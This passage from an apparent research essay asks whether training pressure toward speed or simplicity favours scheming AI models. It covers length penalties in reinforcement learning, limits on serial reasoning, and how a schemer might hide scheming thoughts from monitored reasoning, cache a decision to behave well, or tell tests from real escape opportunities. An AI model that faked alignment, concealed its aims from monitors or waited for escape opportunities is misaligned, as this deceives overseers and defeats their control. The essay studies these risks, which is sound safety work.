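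A preference for simple models may favour deceptive ones. *Distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment* summarizes the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger's argument that deceptive models are simpler than genuinely aligned ones but slower. Hubinger doubts that developers could use this difference in speed to prevent deception, because models limited to less computation would perform too poorly to compete.

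Carlsmith compares the two effects with a rough calculation. Suppose a network with 1,000 layers can take 10,000 steps in a row for each input, deciding to do well in training takes ten steps, and the network can't start on its task until it has decided. The decision then uses 10 / 10,000 = 0.1 percent of the available computation. A schemer can have a simpler goal, because almost any goal gives it a reason to do well in training, but Carlsmith estimates that this saves at most 0.0001 percent of the parameters. On these figures, the loss of speed outweighs the benefit of simplicity.

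Carlsmith nevertheless gives the argument limited weight. Both effects are so small that they could be "in the noise" compared with decisions such as when to stop training or how much written working to allow a model. The calculation also assumes that the model must repeat the decision for every input and can't work on its task at the same time. A model with a memory could store the conclusion, and a parallel network could make the decision while working on the task.

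The results on multi-step questions suggest that deciding to behave well because it pays would take up much more of a single pass. Carlsmith's 10,000 steps are close to the upper bounds for Gemma 3, but most of those steps are elementary operations inside long sums. If a step of reasoning is more like a hop between two facts, GPT-6 Astra can usually manage about five in one pass and often fails at six. A decision that took ten such steps would then be impossible within a single pass, not just slightly disfavoured. This comparison is rough too, since recalling obscure facts may be harder than recognizing that good behaviour pays.

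Carlsmith also distinguishes two ways speed could matter. Extra reasoning could lower a model's reward by using capacity the task needs, or training could favour fast computation even when the reward is the same. Only the second involves a speed bias, and a bag of heuristics might seem to be evidence of one.

### Why models learn heuristics

If a serial method needs more sequential steps than a model's layers can perform, the model has to use a parallel one. This limit explains well why a 12-layer network doesn't simulate 100 rearrangements one by one, and it plausibly explains why some models fail at four hops. It is a poor explanation for the results on three-digit subtraction and four-digit multiplication, because those networks had enough layers for an exact method. A limit on what a network can do is not a preference, so we can only find a preference in cases where both methods fit into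 the network.

Another explanation is that training finds partial solutions first. Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights in many small steps that each reduce the prediction error. A neuron that makes results between 150 and 180 more likely reduces the error immediately. Borrowing helps only if the network can also separate the digits and combine them in the right order, so the first piece of a borrowing mechanism may not reduce the error. The multiplication network trained only on answers got stuck in this way after it learned the easy digits.

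Nikankin and colleagues suggest that models may be overfitting to simple strategies that they learn early. It is unclear whether regularization, the usual remedy for overfitting, would help. Their explanation does not directly involve the number of steps. A long serial method could also develop gradually if each stage were useful by itself. That may be why GPT-2 learned to solve equations step by step, since its training data included both shorter and longer chains.

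The training data also determine how much each improvement helps. In long addition, for example, a short lookahead determines most carries. The GPT-2 experiment shows the influence of data most directly, because shuffling the equations was enough to turn a network that worked step by step into one that relied on a parallel shortcut. If a strong bias toward speed had determined the outcome, the network should have used the shortcut with or without shuffling. The experiment doesn't rule out a weak bias that matters only when two methods are equally accurate.

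The remaining explanation is that training penalizes computation itself. Ordinary next-token training has no such penalty. For each token, the training error is

loss = −log p(correct next token)

and the formula doesn't depend on how many layers did useful work. The architecture removes most other reasons to economize. As Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) explains, the base model behind this reasoning model has 78 layers, and every token passes through all of them. In half of the layers, the model chooses among 512 specialized subnetworks, or "experts", but it always uses eight. An easy token therefore costs as much as a hard one. Microsoft AI did compare designs by their cost and speed, but that determined the shape of the network before the main training run. Once the shape is fixed, leaving a layer idle saves nothing.

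One computation can still limit another indirectly, because the layers and neurons it uses may not be available for other jobs. But this can favour longer methods as well as shorter ones, and two of the results are not what a simple preference for the fewest steps would predict. Llama 3.1 8B uses a longer method that goes through plain addition when it counts months, apparently because it can reuse its addition module. The GPT-2 and Pythia models that tracked three objects used a tree of pairs, although a method with fewer sequential steps exists.

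Heuristics can also be fast without being simple. Llama 3 8B uses thousands of neurons for each arithmetic operation, far more than the number of rules in schoolbook addition. Some theories instead explain what networks learn by the simplicity of a solution or the number of parameter settings that produce it. A bag of heuristics isn't clearly evidence for or against these theories.

Most of the heuristics in these studies can be explained as partial solutions or as rules for common inputs, and none of the findings requires a direct preference for speed. But a speed bias would often predict the same result, because a rule that helps by itself is usually also shallow.

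Training might work against scheming because of the way it builds partial solutions. Like a mechanism for borrowing in subtraction, a chain of reasoning from a distant aim to good behaviour is useful in training only when it is complete. But this obstacle would be much smaller for a model that had already learned to plan, since it would need only a new aim.

### Written reasoning has a price

A model that writes longer reasoning uses more compute. Whether training takes this into account depends on the reward. Reasoning models learn largely by reinforcement learning, in which they attempt problems and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that a reward based only on the final answer is the same for a correct response of 50 tokens as for one of 2,000. Models trained with such a reward often write thousands of tokens.

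Developers who pay for those tokens have a reason to change the reward. In Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, models with public weights generally used more tokens than closed ones for similar tasks. Nous Research concludes that developers of the closed models, including OpenAI, optimize them to use fewer tokens to cut costs.

Microsoft AI has published the details of its length penalty. For most of the training, an answer lost

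0.25 × (share of attempts that solve the problem) × (length of the answer / maximum length)

The maximum length started at 8,000 tokens and doubled in stages to 128,000. At the 8,000-token stage, a 4,000-token answer lost 0.1 if the model solved the problem 80 percent of the time, but only 0.0125 if it solved the problem 10 percent of the time. The penalty therefore discouraged rambling on easy problems while still allowing long reasoning on hard ones. Microsoft AI removed the penalty in the final, 128,000-token stage.

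We can use this formula to estimate how much reward a model would lose by thinking about scheming. Adding 100 tokens of such reasoning to an answer would reduce the reward by 0.25 × 0.8 × 100 / 8,000 = 0.0025 on the easier problem at the first stage, by about 0.0003 at the 64,000-token stage, and by nothing at the last stage. The reward for a correct answer is presumably about 1. Microsoft AI's method also divides each answer's advantage over the others by how much the rewards vary, and most of that variation comes from whether answers are right or wrong. So under this reward, Carlsmith's suspicion that the loss would be too small to stand out from the noise looks reasonable. A small but constant disadvantage could still add up over thousands of training steps.

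Other developers also penalize length only part of the time. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), about an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, reports that models trained under rigid token limits often failed to use a higher limit later, and truncated their reasoning even when a problem needed more. The Kimi Team therefore alternated between two kinds of training. In one, the model had to stay within a limit based on the length of its own correct answers, but only on problems it already solved often enough. In the other, it could write up to the overall limit. This cut its output by 25 to 30 percent with almost no loss of performance. Much of the reduction came from removing repeated checks and mechanical calculations.

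### What models drop when length costs them

A badly set penalty can make wrong answers worthwhile. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) describes a model with a billion parameters, Llama-3.2-1B, that received 1 for a correct answer and lost 0.005 for every token. On the school problems in GSM8K, its average response shrank from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 53.9 to 35.6 percent. By the formula, though, its average reward rose:

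before: 0.539 − 0.005 × 78.4 = 0.147

after: 0.356 − 0.005 × 29.4 = 0.209

The model became less accurate because the reward penalized computation enough that using less of it raised the total reward, even with more errors. In this case, the penalty clearly did produce a preference for less computation.

Larger models' reasoning can often be shortened more. According to *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters can lose 90 percent of its reasoning on GSM8K and still answer correctly, because the problems are too easy for it. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports that a penalty adapted to the problem shortened the responses of Qwen3-8B by 28 percent and those of Qwen3-32B by 40 percent, while accuracy fell by at most 2.5 points.

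The effect of a length penalty also depends on when it is applied. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), small models had to multiply a list of inputs. The penalty made a model fast and accurate if the model had already learned to produce correct answers of medium length. Applying the same penalty to an earlier version of the model made training fail. A model apparently has to learn a shorter method before a penalty can make it use that method.

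*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates how much each step of the reasoning raises the probability of the correct answer and penalizes the least useful steps most. On average, this cut the length of the reasoning by 64.3 percent and raised accuracy by 5.7 percent. Such a method would penalize a scheming model much more heavily than a penalty on total length would, because thoughts about escaping don't help solve a mathematics problem. It could also teach the model to leave those thoughts out of its written reasoning while keeping the aim behind them.

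*Side effects of length penalty in RL* looked for side effects of this kind by training Qwen3-4B on mathematics with a length penalty that applied only to correct answers. The model kept its accuracy on competition problems but got worse at counting the spelling mistakes in a 2,500-token text that contained one. The original model recited the text word by word and was right 94 percent of the time. The trained model was right 84 percent of the time, and half of its failures began with a plan to check whole paragraphs instead. When the researchers told it to work step by step, it went back to checking every word.

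So the model could still carry out the longer procedure but had become more likely to skip it. This shows a preference for speed more directly than any of the eight cases does. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from 100 attempts by each version at one text, and the difference is only about 2.3 standard deviations.

The same researchers also gave the models questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. As the penalty shortened the reasoning, a larger share of the answers that switched to the hinted option openly relied on the hint in their reasoning. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning, though the finding depends on how one defines reliance on the hint. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, caution that shorter reasoning may only mean that the model stopped sooner, not that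 it reached its answer sooner.

### When training produces too little parallel work

Kimi K2.5 can also divide a task among several copies of a model, called subagents, that work at the same time. A main agent decides when to do this, and only the main agent learns during this part of the training. The Kimi Team found that the main agent tended to end up doing everything itself, which they call "serial collapse". To prevent this, they added a reward for creating subagents. That reward alone would have encouraged the main agent to create many subagents with nothing useful to do, so they added another for subagents finishing their assigned tasks. They reduced both extra rewards to zero over the course of training.

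They also limited the number of "critical steps", which measure how long the work takes when some of it happens in parallel:

critical steps = sum over all stages of (main agent's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)

If the main agent takes one step to start three subagents, and these take 5, 8 and 20 steps, the stage counts as 21 critical steps instead of 34. Adding a fourth subagent that takes 15 steps would not change this count, but shortening the longest job would lower it. In broad searches for information, the finished system was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent and also more accurate.

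Here the serial depth is at the level of whole agents, and the developers had to penalize it before the system learned to work in parallel. The result is weak evidence about what happens inside a forward pass, where every layer already computes in parallel. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that training generally favors parallel methods.

### Would a schemer need to think for long?

Even if scheming takes long deliberation, a model that can reason in writing has plenty of room for it. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* discusses R1-Zero, DeepSeek's early reasoning model. It could reason for many steps and knew a lot about AI training, and its developers hadn't trained it to make its reasoning look harmless. Yet its written reasoning in ordinary training contained no signs of scheming. The post argues that pressure to keep reasoning short can't explain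 this, because the training was too tolerant of wasted tokens. Researchers could test this claim by starting R1-Zero's training with a model that already begins its reasoning with a short scheming passage. The post gives a 75 percent chance that a similar amount of training would not remove the scheming, even with a mild length penalty.

The post offers other explanations. Reinforcement learning changes a model relatively little, so its reasoning stays close to the human writing it learned from, which rarely shows someone working hard at mathematics as part of a scheme. The same weights also produce short and long reasoning, so a model that is harmless when it reasons briefly will tend to stay harmless when it reasons at length. Speed has an indirect role here, because limits on short reasoning may influence long reasoning. For the first AI systems that could speed up safety research tenfold,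 these considerations lowered the post's estimate of the chance of scheming from about 25 percent to about 15 percent.

One commenter objected that an OpenAI model reasons at great length about what its reward might be. The post's author replied that these examples came from tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and restricted the claim to regular training environments.

According to the same post, powerful scheming probably needs more serial steps than a single forward pass contains. Models struggle with long chains of reasoning steps that they don't write out, which supports this. A schemer would then have to do some of its planning in writing, where developers could read it and a stepwise penalty could reduce it. This protection would weaken if models gained much more depth, for example by running their layers in loops.

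The opposite answer is that scheming could become a habit. As Carlsmith notes, a model might store the conclusion "do well in training" instead of working it out each time. It would then behave well with almost no extra computation. But the stored conclusion would take up parameters, which reduces the advantage of having a simple goal. Training might also keep the conclusion, which directly produces good behaviour, and discard the aim that led to it, in which case the model would no longer be a schemer.

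A scheming model's decision to wait is easier to store than its judgement of when to act. A model could learn quick rules for recognizing a test, just as OthelloGPT learned rules for recognizing captured discs. In the discussion of *The speed simplicity prior is probably anti deceptive*, one participant points out that a goal made of "a large pile of heuristics" takes up much more space than a compact one. A model with such a goal would also initially lack the heuristics for pursuing a new one, so it couldn't easily switch from honest work to deception. Scheming by heuristics would take little time but a lot of storage, like the arithmetic neurons in Llama.

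Carlsmith makes a related argument about performance by comparing two people who stack bricks for a million years, one because they love it and the other for a distant payment. The one who loves it will probably be better at it, thanks to many small habits and preferences about the bricks themselves. If a model's goals are also a jumble of local habits, training may favour habits that serve the task directly over reasoning that arrives at the task indirectly. Carlsmith considers this speculative and gives it little weight.

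The eight cases suggest another difficulty for a schemer that relies on habit. Learned rules work best in situations that are common in training and fail in rare ones, as the carry estimate does when the next column adds up to 9. Tests and ordinary tasks are common in training, so rules for behaving well in them could become reliable. Real opportunities to escape are rare, and a trap would be designed to look like one. To tell a real opportunity from a trap, a schemer would probably need the slow checking that Carlsmith describes, unless it were willing to act on a guess.
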